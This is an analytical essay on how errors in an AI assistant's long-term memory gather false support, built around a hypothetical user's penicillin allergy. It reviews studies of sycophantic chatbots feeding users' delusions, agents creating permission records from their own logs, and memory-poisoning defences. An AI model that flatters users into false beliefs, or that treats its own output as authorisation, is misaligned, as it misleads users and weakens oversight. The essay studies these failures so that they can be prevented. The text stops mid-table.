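In OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT's accuracy on questions whose right answer changes over time rose from 52.2% with the 2025 system to 75.1% with the 2026 one, according to Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*. This was the weakest of the three abilities OpenAI measured in 2025 and improved the most, by 23 points, compared with 15 for recalling facts and 16 for following preferences.

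When ChatGPT rewrites a planned trip to Singapore as one that took place, it does more than mark the plan as expired. It can tell from the date that the plan is no longer in the future, but not that the user went. If the user cancelled without telling ChatGPT, the rewritten memory is false, and it looks more certain than the original. "You planned to go to Singapore in July 2026" would be true whether or not the user went.

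Most claims have no end date, and many systems gradually lower their weight instead. This is harder to justify. In the AGM model, beliefs change only when new information arrives, and the age of Ana's statement isn't evidence that it was false. But it does give her more time to have changed. If a fact of a certain kind stops being true at a constant rate $\lambda$, the probability that it still holds after time $t$ is

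$$P(\text{still true}) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

This makes decay reasonable for "Ana is vegetarian" but not for "Ana was vegetarian in March 2025", which can't become less true. The rate should also depend on the kind of claim: zero for a birthplace, low for a diet and very high for a mood. Estimating these rates requires data on real people, some of which *HorizonBench* (2026) collected by asking 160 people to rate the same 52 preferences in seven surveys, and by following how preferences changed around planned life events.

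Using a single decay rate for every memory would be dangerous. With a half-life of 30 days, the entry for Ana's allergy would keep 0.02% of its original weight after a year. If an assistant treated that weight as the probability that she is allergic, the probability would be far below the 1% at which caution about amoxicillin was still worthwhile in the earlier example, even though the assistant had no evidence that the drug was safe for her. Even if the weight affected only retrieval, the entry might not reach the prompt when she needed an antibiotic.

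To protect useful facts, *ElephantBroker* measures recency from the last time the system used them. Facts the system has never recalled decay from the day they were stored. The record of Ana's taste in films stays fresh because she asks about films every week, while the record of her allergy fades because she is rarely ill. It would be better to measure recency from the last time Ana or a document confirmed the fact, since the assistant's own use of an entry doesn't show that it is still true. When that date is long past and a mistake would be serious, the assistant should ask her whether anything has changed and keep the precaution until she answers.

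## How a stored error gathers support

A wrong entry that nobody corrects can become a self-reinforcing error. When the assistant uses it, new entries, actions and remarks may seem to confirm it, although the assistant has received no *external evidence*, meaning input that did not originate in its own memory or output.

A stored error can gather support in three ways. The assistant can count copies of the claim as evidence for it. It can act on the claim in a way that keeps it from encountering contrary evidence. Or it can tell the user something that the user later repeats, and then treat the repetition as the user's own testimony.

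### Counting copies as evidence

Suppose Ana's first remark had been "I think I might be allergic to penicillin." An extraction step could still save it as "User is allergic to penicillin". *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) examines this loss of uncertainty. In its example, a memory system turns a casual, hedged remark into a confident, dated entry stating that Alice is an administrator. Alice has only a viewer's clearance, but an agent that reads the entry grants her access anyway.

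The agent responded to how confident the entry sounded, regardless of the source it named. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, naming an apparently reliable source did sway models, but that source contradicted the user. Every version of the entry about Alice made the same false claim, so the agent had no conflicting claim to consider. Source labels may therefore help a model choose between conflicting claims without making it doubt a claim that nothing contradicts.

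*Manufactured Confidence* concludes that an agent should never base a decision on a single memory, and that it can tell true entries from false ones only by checking a second source. But an agent can easily mistake a copy of the same entry for a second source.

#### The noisy-OR rule

BeliefMem, the system introduced in *Belief Memory*, gives each stored claim a score between 0 and 1. When a new observation supports a claim with score $p$, BeliefMem updates the score with a rule called noisy-OR:

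$$p_{\text{new}} = \min\big(1 - (1 - p)(1 - \Delta),\ 0.99\big)$$

Here $\Delta$ is a language model's estimate of the strength of the new observation. An observation of strength 0.4 removes 40% of the remaining doubt, $1 - p$. The cap of 0.99 stops any claim from becoming certain.

The table starts from a score of 0.5 and applies the rule with strength 0.4 each time the allergy appears in a new entry.

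| Month | New entry | Written from | Score if every entry counts | Score if each source counts once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Ana's remark | What she said | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| March | Summary of the chat | The remark | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| April | Medical profile | The summary | 0.892 | 0.70 |
| May | Packing list with a medical bracelet | The profile | 0.935 | 0.70 |

The last column is correct because Ana's remark is still the only evidence. If every entry counts as evidence, the remaining doubt falls from 0.30 to about 0.065 between February and May, although nobody has learned anything new about her allergy. The eighth entry would raise the score to the cap.

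BeliefMem's actual numbers differ from these. It starts every new claim between 0.7 and 0.9, so a hedged remark that the language model rated at 0.4 would enter the store at 0.7. It also takes its observations from conversations, so a summary would not raise the score by itself. But if the assistant writes "since you're allergic to penicillin" in an answer and the extraction step reads the assistant's turns, that sentence counts as another observation.

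#### Why independence matters

Noisy-OR treats $\Delta$ as the chance that an observation is enough to establish the claim. The claim remains in doubt only if every observation falls short, so the rule multiplies the observations' chances of falling short. This is correct only if the observations are independent.

Bayes' rule shows what a copy is worth. Let $a$ mean that Ana is allergic, $r_1$ that she said so, and $r_2$ that the summary says so. Then

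$$\frac{P(a \mid r_1, r_2)}{P(\neg a \mid r_1, r_2)} = \frac{P(a)}{P(\neg a)} \cdot \frac{P(r_1 \mid a)}{P(r_1 \mid \neg a)} \cdot \frac{P(r_2 \mid r_1, a)}{P(r_2 \mid r_1, \neg a)}$$

The software wrote the summary from Ana's remark, so once she had made the remark, the summary was equally likely to mention the allergy whether or not she had it. The last fraction is therefore 1, and the summary doesn't change the probability that she has the allergy.

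Ana's own repetitions add a little evidence. If she mentions the allergy again in April, the first remark probably wasn't a joke or a typing error, but the assistant has learned nothing about whether her mother was right about the rash. Counting Ana only once slightly undervalues the repetition, but that is a much smaller error than treating each mention as new evidence.

#### Older work on double counting

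Computer scientists met this problem in the 1980s, when Judea Pearl designed an algorithm for belief networks, which are graphs of claims linked by probabilities. Each claim sends each neighbour a summary of the evidence that bears on it, leaving out whatever came from that neighbour. The answers are exact if only one path connects any two claims. If the network contains a loop, evidence can travel around it and return to where it started, where it appears to be new evidence.

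Engineers who combine readings from several sensors call the same error *data incest*. Suppose two radar stations track an aircraft. Station A sends its estimate to station B, which combines the two stations' estimates and sends back the result. If A then combines that result with its original estimate, it counts its own measurement twice. The position may be about right, but its calculated uncertainty will be too small. Averaging two independent estimates that each have a variance of 4 gives a variance of 2, but averaging an estimate with a copy of itself leaves the variance at 4.

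One solution is to record which measurements each estimate contains. When that information is missing, engineers can use covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published in 1997. It averages the precision of the two estimates where the usual method adds it:

$$\frac{1}{v} = \frac{\omega}{v_1} + \frac{1 - \omega}{v_2}, \qquad 0 \le \omega \le 1$$

When two estimates each have variance 4, the method gives a combined variance of 4 for any weight $\omega$. It is never overconfident, but it wastes information when the estimates are independent.

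Many assistants keep no scores and put the retrieved entries directly in the prompt, which leaves the counting to the language model. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) tests how models handle reports that share a source by comparing their estimates with exact probabilities. It measures separately whether a model follows an instruction about such reports and whether its estimate gets closer to the correct one, because a model can do one without the other. It also cites a finding that repeating identical evidence can improve weaker models' answers and harm stronger models' answers, so a fix that works for one model may not work for another.

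Copies can also keep other evidence out of the prompt. If the prompt has room for five entries and the store holds six versions of the allergy claim, a search for "penicillin" could return five of them and leave out the clinic's letter.

#### Summaries that copy themselves

Some systems keep one summary and rewrite it repeatedly, so each version is partly a copy of the last. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) traces an error through such a summary, kept by an agent carrying out a task in a simulated building. The summary stated that the agent was in the bathroom and that a metal pot contained an unknown substance. The next observation showed that the agent was in the kitchen and that the pot was empty. The rewritten summary corrected the location but kept the false claim about the pot.

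The claim stayed in the summary through several more rewrites, although the agent kept observing an empty pot. It then became vague and finally disappeared, but the summary never recorded that the pot was empty. The location had been corrected but later became wrong again.

This single run shows that a model can read contrary evidence and apply it to only one of two claims in the same summary. Choi and colleagues selected the run afterwards, so it doesn't show how common such errors are. They also compared ways of training the model that writes the summaries. The best method raised the average score on unseen science tasks from 45.2 to 49.0, but they didn't measure whether it made errors less persistent. A summary could also contain fewer old errors because it dropped most of its history, including correct facts.

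### Avoiding the evidence against a claim

In the main example from *Belief Memory*, an agent's calls to an online service, API X, time out several times, and the agent stores "API X failed". The service may only have been limiting requests temporarily, but because the agent now avoids it, the agent never makes the call that would show that API X is working. The entry therefore stays in memory. Each success with another tool can also reinforce the lesson to avoid API X.

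Acting on a false claim can produce more direct support. Suppose the assistant has stored "antibiotics cure colds" and tells Ana that an antibiotic might help. She takes one and feels well a week later, so the assistant records that the treatment worked. Most colds clear up in about that time anyway, so her recovery was equally likely whether or not the claim is true, and the last fraction in the formula is again about 1.

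The amoxicillin warning is even harder to disprove. If Ana avoids the drug for ten years, she will have no reaction to it whether or not she is allergic. An assistant can retry an API in a few seconds, but it can't reasonably have Ana take amoxicillin to check the warning, so it has to ask her or suggest an allergy test.

#### Keeping rival explanations

BeliefMem addresses this by storing several explanations of the same observations, each with its own score. For the timeouts, these could be "API X has failed" and "API X is limiting requests". The scores don't have to add up to 1. When the agent looks up API X, it sees up to four explanations with their scores, which gives it a reason to try the call again.

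This works only if the language model generates the right alternative, because BeliefMem stores only explanations that some observation supports. If the model never records the infection as a possible cause of Ana's rash, that possibility won't be in memory when she next needs an antibiotic.

BeliefMem did well on two benchmarks. On LoCoMo, which tests recall over long conversations, it scored 42.4 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answers. Mem0 scored 41.0 according to its developers and 35.2 when the BeliefMem researchers ran it. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the agent completed 59.9% of tasks with BeliefMem, 54.0% with the best alternative and 22.4% with no memory. The 59.9% result used half of the available memories, and with all of them the agent completed 58.7%.

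| Version of BeliefMem | LoCoMo score | ALFWorld tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 42.4 | 59.9% |
| Several explanations, scores hidden from the agent | 28.5 | 51.8% |
| Only the most likely explanation | 22.6 | 28.7% |

For the household tasks, most of the benefit came from seeing the alternatives at all. For the conversations, the scores mattered more.

However, neither benchmark tests the API X loop. In ALFWorld, the researchers built the memory from expert demonstrations before the evaluation began, so the agent's choices never affected what it remembered. In a separate experiment that came closer to testing the loop, they planted 102 badly wrong conclusions in BeliefMem's store, then supplied a random mix of correct and misleading observations. BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many conclusions as a memory that held one conclusion per topic, and needed 4.75 updates on average.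 But the agent received these observations whatever it did, whereas an agent in the loop avoids the actions that would produce them.

#### One contrary observation

BeliefMem treats contradiction very differently from confirmation. When an observation supports a different conclusion on the same topic, BeliefMem cuts the old conclusion's score to 0.25, however high it was, and archives the previous value. The table continues Ana's example. The letter enters at the maximum of 0.9, and her later remark has a strength of 0.4.

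| Event | "Allergic" | "Not allergic" |
|---|---|---|
| The four entries from February to May | 0.935 | Not stored |
| Ana uploads the clinic's letter | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Ana mentions her allergy out of habit | 0.55 | 0.25 |

The second row is reassuring because the high score built up by the copies did not protect the claim once real evidence arrived. The drawback, shown in the third row, is that one careless remark reverses the ranking, because the rule ignores whether a contrary observation comes from an allergy test or a habit. *Belief Memory* criticises ordinary memory because, after a correction, the next temporary error "flips it right back". BeliefMem's scores can flip just as quickly, although the agent still sees the other conclusion.

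BeliefMem also has to file each observation under the right topic. If it files the letter's test result separately from the stored allergy, the score for "allergic" stays at 0.935. If it files everything under "Ana's allergies", a note about latex lowers the penicillin score, much as the cold replaced the allergy in *Ground Truth First*.

### Loops in agents that perform tasks

Several experiments have looked for self-reinforcing errors in agents that keep notes on their own work. These agents, like the one with the metal pot, carry out tasks in simulated environments. None of the experiments involves memories about a user.

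*Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) used old logs of GPT-3.5 on ALFWorld to study agents that write a reflection after each failed attempt and read it before the next. In 16 of the 50 tasks that needed at least one reflection, half or more of the later reflections were near copies of earlier ones. None of the 121 reflections on those tasks named the task's object. In one task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine. All 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, even though the agent read the correct task description at the start of every attempt.

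To find out whether the notes caused the failures, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks and wiped the memory before each attempt. The agent solved two of them on the first try, compared with seven and eight attempts in the original logs. It still did not solve the other 14 within ten attempts, so the researchers conclude that those tasks were too hard for it.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the paper's results table. The table lists how many attempts the agent originally needed for each of the 16 tasks with its notes in place, and the number is below ten for 12 of them. Yet none is marked as solved in that condition. If the listed attempts ended in success, wiping the memory made most of the tasks harder. The two quick successes are good evidence that false notes can hinder an agent, but the experiment doesn't show that they usually do.

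More specific feedback seems to help. When agents learned only whether they had succeeded, their notes got stuck in 32% of the household tasks and 82% of the tasks in a shopping simulation. In programming, where tests identify the exact failure, the figure was 17%. Dixit and colleagues used ordinary software to extract the failed actions from the household logs and add them to the prompt. The share of reflections that named the right object rose from 0 to 86%, but the agent still solved only three of the 16 tasks. GPT-4o-mini, a newer model, named the right object every time without this help and solved two, so part of the problem was that the original model was older.

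#### Errors that return after deletion

A false note can also come back after it is deleted. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this *error reproduction*. An agent draws a faulty rule from past tasks, follows it in a new task, and saves a record of what it did. Later it studies that record and infers the same rule again. Deleting the original rule doesn't change the records the agent made while following it.

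Ana's assistant would make a similar mistake if it inferred her allergy again from the medical bracelet after she had withdrawn the claim.

The researchers compared two agents that each wrote rules for the current task. One stored its rules for later tasks, and the other discarded its own and kept only records of what had happened. The table shows the share of new tasks that each completed.

| Model and benchmark | Rules discarded | Rules stored |
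|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household tasks | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Discarding the rules gave better results every time, though the gain was much smaller for the stronger model on household tasks. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the harm came from error reproduction, because stored rules can also mislead an agent directly.

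To look for error reproduction itself, the researchers flagged rules that were associated with worse results when the agent used them, then traced which later rules came from tasks done using flagged ones. In most of the six settings, these later rules were more likely to be flagged too, by up to 55 percentage points. This is only an association. Difficult tasks could produce both the bad results and the flagged rules, and the researchers give no group sizes for the comparison. They describe the result as consistent with error reproduction, and it doesn't support a stronger claim.

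Stored rules can also help. On 30 tasks from another benchmark, the Qwen model succeeded 23% of the time with no rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with incorrect ones. The correct rules helped far more than the incorrect ones hurt, since the drop from 23% to 20% is about one task.

#### Removing a single false belief

The cleanest test comes from *Is this machine playing?* by Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026). They left 13 agents running Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for 30 hours each, without a task. The software cleared the context every hour, so an agent carried over only what it had written in its files. One agent wrongly wrote that its command for placing blocks couldn't stack them reliably, and that it should throw them instead.

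The researchers erased every mention of this belief and changed nothing else. They then asked the edited agent and an intact copy to build the tallest tower they could, five times each. The edited agent built significantly taller towers, so the belief must have caused the difference. But the agent had already been among the weakest builders, so we can't infer much from this result about how common such errors are.

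Another agent on the island corrected a false belief on its own. It had recorded that a rock could not be placed, but it tried again from a higher spot and succeeded. It then used the rock to reach the highest point on the island. Memory was also useful overall. In one hour, agents with 30 hours of notes placed an average of 10.3 objects on the highest point, compared with 3.5 for agents with empty files. Their notes held useful techniques as well as errors, but Cloos and colleagues found that the agents rarely deleted anything they had written.

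It isn't clear whether memories about users are more or less vulnerable than memories about tasks. An agent that stacks blocks finds out immediately if a tower falls, but an assistant may wait years for evidence about Ana's allergy. But Ana can read an entry and object to it.

### When the assistant's words return as testimony

Ana can't correct the assistant's error if she already believes it. In April, the assistant tells her to avoid amoxicillin because of her allergy. In June, she writes, "I can't take amoxicillin, so what should I ask the pharmacist for?" The extraction step accurately saves "Ana said she can't take amoxicillin". The warning, originally a derived claim, is now also stored as a user-asserted claim with no link to the allergy. When the clinic's letter arrives, the assistant withdraws its own inference but keeps Ana's statement.

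Attributed storage doesn't prevent this, since Ana really did say it. A check for circular justification doesn't catch it either, because the assistant has no record of how Ana came to believe the error. Giving strong trust to people's statements about their own health would make the error more persistent. If Ana also tells her dentist and later uploads the dentist's notes, the assistant could even treat its own inference as a verified claim.

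*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) trains models to recognise such returns. Its matched transcripts teach a model to keep its estimate when a report relays earlier information and to change it when the evidence is new. Control tests showed that the trained models had not just become reluctant to update. In a simulation where a model's predictions affected its later inputs, the training reduced the amplification. But these transcripts stated where each report came from. Ana is unlikely to add "as you told me in April", so an assistant would have to find the connection itself by comparing her statement with its earlier answers.

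#### A model of mutual reinforcement

The user's confidence can grow as well. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, model a user who is unsure which of two claims is true and starts at 50% for each. Every round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, choosing each claim with the probability she currently gives it.
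2. The chatbot privately looks at two pieces of data, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. With probability $\pi$ it is sycophantic and reports whatever will most increase her belief in the opinion she stated, even if it has to make something up. Otherwise it reports one of the two pieces at random.
4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

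Each report changes her odds by a factor of 1.5, so she reaches 99% confidence in a claim once she has heard 12 more reports for it than against it ($1.5^{12}$ is about 130). If her early opinions happen to favour the false claim, a sycophantic chatbot supplies reports that support it. These reports make her more likely to state the claim again, and the chatbot then supplies more.

The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of $\pi$. The user almost never became 99% sure of the false claim with an impartial chatbot, but she did in half of the conversations with a chatbot that was always sycophantic. Even at $\pi = 0.1$, this happened significantly more often than with the impartial chatbot. For comparison, the paper cites an estimate that real models are sycophantic 50 to 70% of the time.

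A sycophantic chatbot caused more of these spirals than one that made up reports at random, at every value of $\pi$ above zero, because the random reports didn't depend on what the user had just said. Restricting the sycophantic chatbot to true data reduced the spirals but didn't eliminate them, because it could still choose which data to report. Falsehood alone therefore doesn't explain the result. Users who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic were less vulnerable, but not immune.

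This time the user makes the mistake of double counting. She treats each report as new information about the world, even though her own opinion influenced which report she received. The model leaves out that real people have other sources, such as friends and doctors, and can stop asking, so its rates are not predictions about real users.

#### What chat logs show

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for mutual influence between users and chatbots in 390,447 messages from 19 people's real conversations. Many of the 19 were members of a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. A language model labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion, such as the belief that the user had made the chatbot sentient. It labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as delusional.

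The statistical model predicts whether a speaker's next message will be delusional from two accumulated influences, one from the other speaker and one from the speaker's own earlier messages:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{delusional})}{P(\text{not delusional})} = \alpha + \beta_{\text{other}}\, z_{\text{other}} + \beta_{\text{self}}\, z_{\text{self}}$$

Each $z$ rises when its speaker endorses a delusion, then fades at a constant rate. Each $\beta$ is the strength of that influence.

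| Influence | Strength ($\beta$) | Half-life, in turns of the speaker affected |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.52 |
| User on self | 1.01 | 2.40 |

Users had a strong effect on the chatbot, but it faded almost at once. The chatbot's effect on its own later messages was weaker but lasted much longer, and it added up to the largest of the four effects. On average, it roughly tripled the odds that the chatbot's next message would be delusional. Removing the chatbot's influence on the user made the statistical model fit the data much worse, which is evidence against the view that chatbots only echo what users already think.

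These are still correlations over time. Something outside the chat, such as a sleepless week, could affect both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies. Mehta and colleagues point out that deliberately varying the chatbot's behaviour in an experiment would be unethical. The labels were also imperfect. For about a quarter of the chatbot messages labelled delusional, and a third of the user messages, most of the human raters disagreed with the label. The sample consists of people whose conversations went badly, so it can't show how often this happens to other users.

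#### How much depends on memory

Neither study shows that persistent memory is necessary for mutual reinforcement. The chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' model has no memory and responds only to the user's latest opinion, so only her beliefs build up over time. In the chat logs, the chatbot's influence on itself doesn't require a memory feature either, because its earlier messages stay in the prompt during the conversation. Some of the 19 people may have had memory switched on, but the analysis doesn't separate its effect, and nobody has yet measured how much memory adds.

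There are reasons to expect memory to make spirals more likely. With a half-life of 2.5 turns, a single message's influence falls below half a percent after 20 turns. A stored entry doesn't fade like this, because the software can put it back in the prompt at the start of any conversation. Without memory, Ana could escape a bad line of reasoning by opening a new chat, as Willison does when a model gets stuck on a bug, but with memory the new chat may begin from the old conclusion. Jain and colleagues also found that memory profiles made three of the five models they tested more sycophantic, and in Chandra and colleagues' model, more sycophancy means more spirals.

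Memory could also help keep an error from gathering support. If the store records that "the assistant suggested this in April", the assistant can recognise its own words when Ana repeats them in June, which a chatbot that forgets every conversation could not do.

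## Formal properties that would block self-reinforcing error

A record that the assistant suggested something in April helps only if the assistant has rules for using it. Seven properties would prevent most of the ways a stored error can gain support.

Let $E_t$ be the set of distinct items of external evidence the assistant has received by time $t$. Ana's message about her allergy is one item and the clinic's letter is another. A second scan of the letter adds nothing to the set, and neither does the assistant's summary of it. Let $w_t(p)$ be the weight the assistant gives to a claim $p$, which could be a probability, a rank, or 1 for "believed" and 0 for "not believed". The model's general knowledge, such as the fact that amoxicillin is a penicillin, comes from training and counts as fixed.

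| Property | Statement | Failure it blocks | A case that violates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Storing "the user said $p$" does not by itself make the assistant believe $p$ | The user's misconceptions become the assistant's | Ana's remark about colds enters the store as "antibiotics cure colds" |
| Grounding | Every belief about the user has a finite, non-circular chain of support that starts from external evidence | Entries support each other with nothing behind them | The assistant guesses that Ana is vegan, saves the guess, and later cites the saved entry |
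| Single Counting | An entry derived from evidence already in $E_t$ does not change $w_t(p)$ | Copies make a claim look well supported | A summary, a profile and a packing list each raise the score of Ana's allergy |
| Neutral Use | Retrieving $p$ or acting on it does not change $w_t(p)$ | Errors that the assistant uses often become hard to remove | The assistant settles conflicts in favour of the entry it has retrieved most |
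| Clean Retraction | After a retraction, the assistant believes what the remaining evidence supports, and only its historical record shows that the claim existed | Conclusions outlive their reasons | The amoxicillin warning stays after Ana withdraws the allergy |
| Openness | For every belief that isn't a logical truth, some finite body of evidence that the assistant would admit would make it give up the belief | Errors become permanent | A filter rejects every document that contradicts the store, including the clinic's letter |
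| Testing | The assistant sometimes looks for evidence that could overturn a belief it acts on | Avoidance hides the evidence against an error | The assistant steers Ana away from penicillins for ten years and never suggests a test |

Most of these properties adapt older ideas, but the wording is new and the list isn't an established standard. Grounding is Doyle's well-founded support with the added requirement that the chain start outside the assistant. Single Counting follows from applying Bayes' rule to copies. Clean Retraction follows a definition by Park and colleagues, and Openness generalises the entrenchment condition that an agent can give up any belief except a logical truth. Attribution turns the distinction between a report and its content into a requirement. Neutral Use and Testing are new as requirements, although some existing systems partly meet them.

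### Where the exact wording matters

Attribution is about what the assistant believes when it answers, so keeping the words "Ana said" in an entry isn't enough. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Mem0 and LangMem both rewrote a hedged false claim as a confident one every time, while a store that kept the original text never did. But naming a source didn't protect agents that were given an inflated budget figure. They approved too much at the same rate (38%) whether the entry stated the figure plainly, attributed it to someone or carried forged provenance. In the access test, an "unverified" tag lowered a Claude Sonnet agent's wrongful approvals only from 72% to 52%.

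Clean Retraction would go wrong if it required the assistant to imagine a past in which Ana never mentioned an allergy. In that past, she might never have taken the test, and the assistant would have to discard the clinic's letter along with her claim. Park and colleagues avoid this by starting from the evidence that exists. If $E_0$ is the evidence before the retraction and $R$ is what the user withdraws, the right answer is whatever follows from

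$$E_1 = E_0 \setminus R$$

The letter stays in $E_1$. Ana's order for a medical bracelet stays there too, so the assistant also needs a record that she placed the order because of the claim she has now withdrawn.

Openness is weak if "finite" can mean "very long". Suppose an assistant starts with a 50% belief in the allergy and wrongly counts 30 copies of the claim, each of which removes 40% of the remaining doubt. The odds are then about 9 million to 1. If each new piece of contrary evidence is ten times as likely when Ana has no allergy, under Bayes' rule it takes seven such pieces to bring the probability below 50%. With a cap of 0.99, like the one in *Belief Memory*, it takes two. A useful version of Openness would therefore limit how much evidence a correction can require.

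### Why a loop without new evidence changes nothing

Grounding, Single Counting and Neutral Use together stop an error from growing through storage and retrieval alone. If a system has all three, the weight of a claim depends only on the claim and on the set of distinct external evidence:

$$w_t(p) = f(p, E_t)$$

Suppose the assistant retrieves "User is allergic to penicillin", mentions the allergy in an answer, and saves a new entry based on that answer. Nothing has arrived from outside, so $E_{t+1} = E_t$, and therefore

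$$w_{t+1}(p) = f(p, E_{t+1}) = f(p, E_t) = w_t(p)$$

The same holds after a thousand such cycles. The assistant doesn't need to know which of its claims are false, and the argument works for any function $f$.

The argument needs all three properties. Without Grounding, an entry could get weight from another entry that has no evidence behind it. Without Single Counting, a claim's weight could depend on how many entries repeat it. Without Neutral Use, it could depend on how many times the assistant has retrieved those entries. The weight may also depend on the claim's date, so that an old claim about Ana's diet gradually counts for less, as long as using the claim doesn't update its date.

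BeliefMem already has Neutral Use. It ranks entries for retrieval by how well they match the request, multiplied by a factor that shrinks with the time since their last update. Only a new observation resets that time, so reading an entry has no effect on it. The passage of time also leaves the entry's probability unchanged. BeliefMem can therefore change how easy a memory is to find without changing how strongly it is believed.

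Security researchers have proved a result close to this one. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) gives each memory item $x$ one of three levels of authority, $D(x)$: untrusted, agent or trusted. It requires that no transformation $\tau$, such as summarising or copying, can raise the level:

$$D(\tau(x)) \sqsubseteq D(x)$$

A memory gains authority only if enough independent trusted parties endorse it, or if the user freshly authorises the specific action. A machine check confirmed that a system with these rules stayed secure in all 3,270 reachable states of a small model. But the theorem covers only which memories can authorise consequential actions, not memories that merely bias an answer, so a false memory of an allergy could still affect the advice Ana receives.

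*PerMIT* (2026), another security design, also holds that repeated content is not an independent endorsement. It counts votes from distinct verified identities and requires more votes than an attacker has identities. This stops one attacker from voting many times, but relatives who all heard about Ana's allergy from her mother would still count as separate votes.

### What the argument leaves out

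The argument shows that an error won't gain weight without new evidence, but its initial weight can still be wrong. Ana's report of her allergy is external evidence, so if her mother misread the rash, the assistant can satisfy all three properties and still keep a false belief at a constant weight for years.

The assistant's own choices also affect what gets into $E_t$. Suppose it wrongly believes that Ana dislikes Thai food, so it recommends only Italian restaurants, and she reports enjoying 20 meals. These reports are true, distinct and external. None is evidence about Thai food, so the false belief gains no weight, but each report makes recommending Italian food look better supported, and the assistant never learns that it was wrong. Single Counting can't help because the problem is missing evidence, which is why Testing is needed.

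The loop through the user is harder to exclude. When Ana repeats the assistant's warning in June, the software adds the claim to $E_t$ because it came from her, even though it isn't external evidence. The assistant could ignore anything that resembles one of its earlier answers, but it would then lose real testimony, since Ana's doctor may have told her the same thing in May. The practical solution is to ask her where she heard it, at least when the answer affects her safety.

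Even text that is easy to label can be mistaken for evidence. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) describes an experiment that copied an agent's own action log back into its history for three rounds. The model that wrote the agent's memories then created 171 permission records that cited only the agent's own log lines, compared with 4 in a control with neutral text. Unauthorised actions rose by less than three percentage points, but the share of legitimate actions the agent carried out fell by 14.3 points. Adding the log lines once had no effect, and the harm built up over the rounds.

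There may also be no fixed function $f$. If a language model counts the evidence, the weight depends on how that model responds to repetition and wording, and it can differ between two runs on the same evidence. The argument applies fully only if ordinary software calculates the weights and the model uses them.

### MemIR, Eywa and ConsistencyGate

Three published designs control what enters memory, and each has some of these properties. MemIR, the design that Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, introduced, separates word-for-word excerpts of the conversation from the claims that a model draws from them. If $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of excerpts and $\mathrm{sup}(x)$ is the support for a claim $x$, then

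$$\varnothing \neq \mathrm{sup}(x) \subseteq \mathcal{S}$$

Every claim must rest directly on at least one excerpt. No claim can rest on another claim, so circular support is impossible. The rule provides only part of Grounding, because it doesn't require the excerpt to come from someone other than the assistant. It doesn't provide Attribution, because Ana's sentence would be enough to support the claim "antibiotics cure colds".

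The restriction doesn't seem to make memory less useful. On BEAM-100K, a test with long conversation histories, MemIR averaged 48.3 and the next best system 40.7. On questions about contradictions, it scored 32.3 against 20.6. It did worse than several other systems on LoCoMo questions that require combining facts from different sessions. None of these tests measured whether errors gather support over time.

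*Eywa* checks each proposed memory against the saved conversation. The wording must overlap with the source, exact values such as dates must match, the memory must be about the right person, and it must preserve negation and uncertainty. The last check would help keep the "might" in "I might be allergic". In an audit of 132 proposed memories, 67% contained no exact value, so they depended on the other three checks. The system rejected 11 of the 132.

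*Eywa* states that provenance shows what a source supports, not what is true. It also counts the assistant's own proposals as evidence, labeled by speaker. With those labels, it could come close to Grounding by excluding the assistant's turns as starting points, but it would still need a separate rule for when to believe Ana.

In *ConsistencyGate*, Zhang and Li (2026) have a model rate five times, from 0 to 1, how strongly the source supports a proposed memory. The system stores the memory if the ratings average at least 0.7. To test this, they took facts from two sets of long conversations and made a false copy of each by changing one detail, such as the country someone had moved from. If the system stored everything, half of its memories would be false.

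| Test set | False memories after filtering | Correct facts stored | False facts stored (calculated from the other two columns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo conversations | 34.1% | 58% | About 30% |
| Multi-Session Chat conversations | 36.7% | 93% | About 54% |

The filter also reduced false memories to 1.2% on short synthetic texts, but Zhang and Li regard this as an upper bound and note that agreement with a source is only a proxy for truth.

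The bigger concern for self-reinforcing error is that, in the two conversation tests, the filter searched the existing memory for support for each new claim, and Zhang and Li had already put the correct facts there. If the memory already contained Ana's false allergy, the same procedure would tend to admit more copies of it and reject the clinic's result. That would violate Grounding, and possibly Openness. Checking each proposed memory only against the message or document it came from would avoid this.

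In *Agent Zero Memory*, Zhu and Wu (2026) add a rule that answers may cite only items the model opened. They conclude that this structurally excludes fabrication. That seems too strong, because a model can open a real entry and still draw a conclusion that the entry doesn't support. The software can check which items the model opened, but judging whether they support the answer takes interpretation.

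### What the formal theories guarantee

In the table, "permits" means that some versions of a theory have the property and others don't.

| Property | AGM revision | Entrenchment | Truth maintenance | Ranking functions | Bayesian updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
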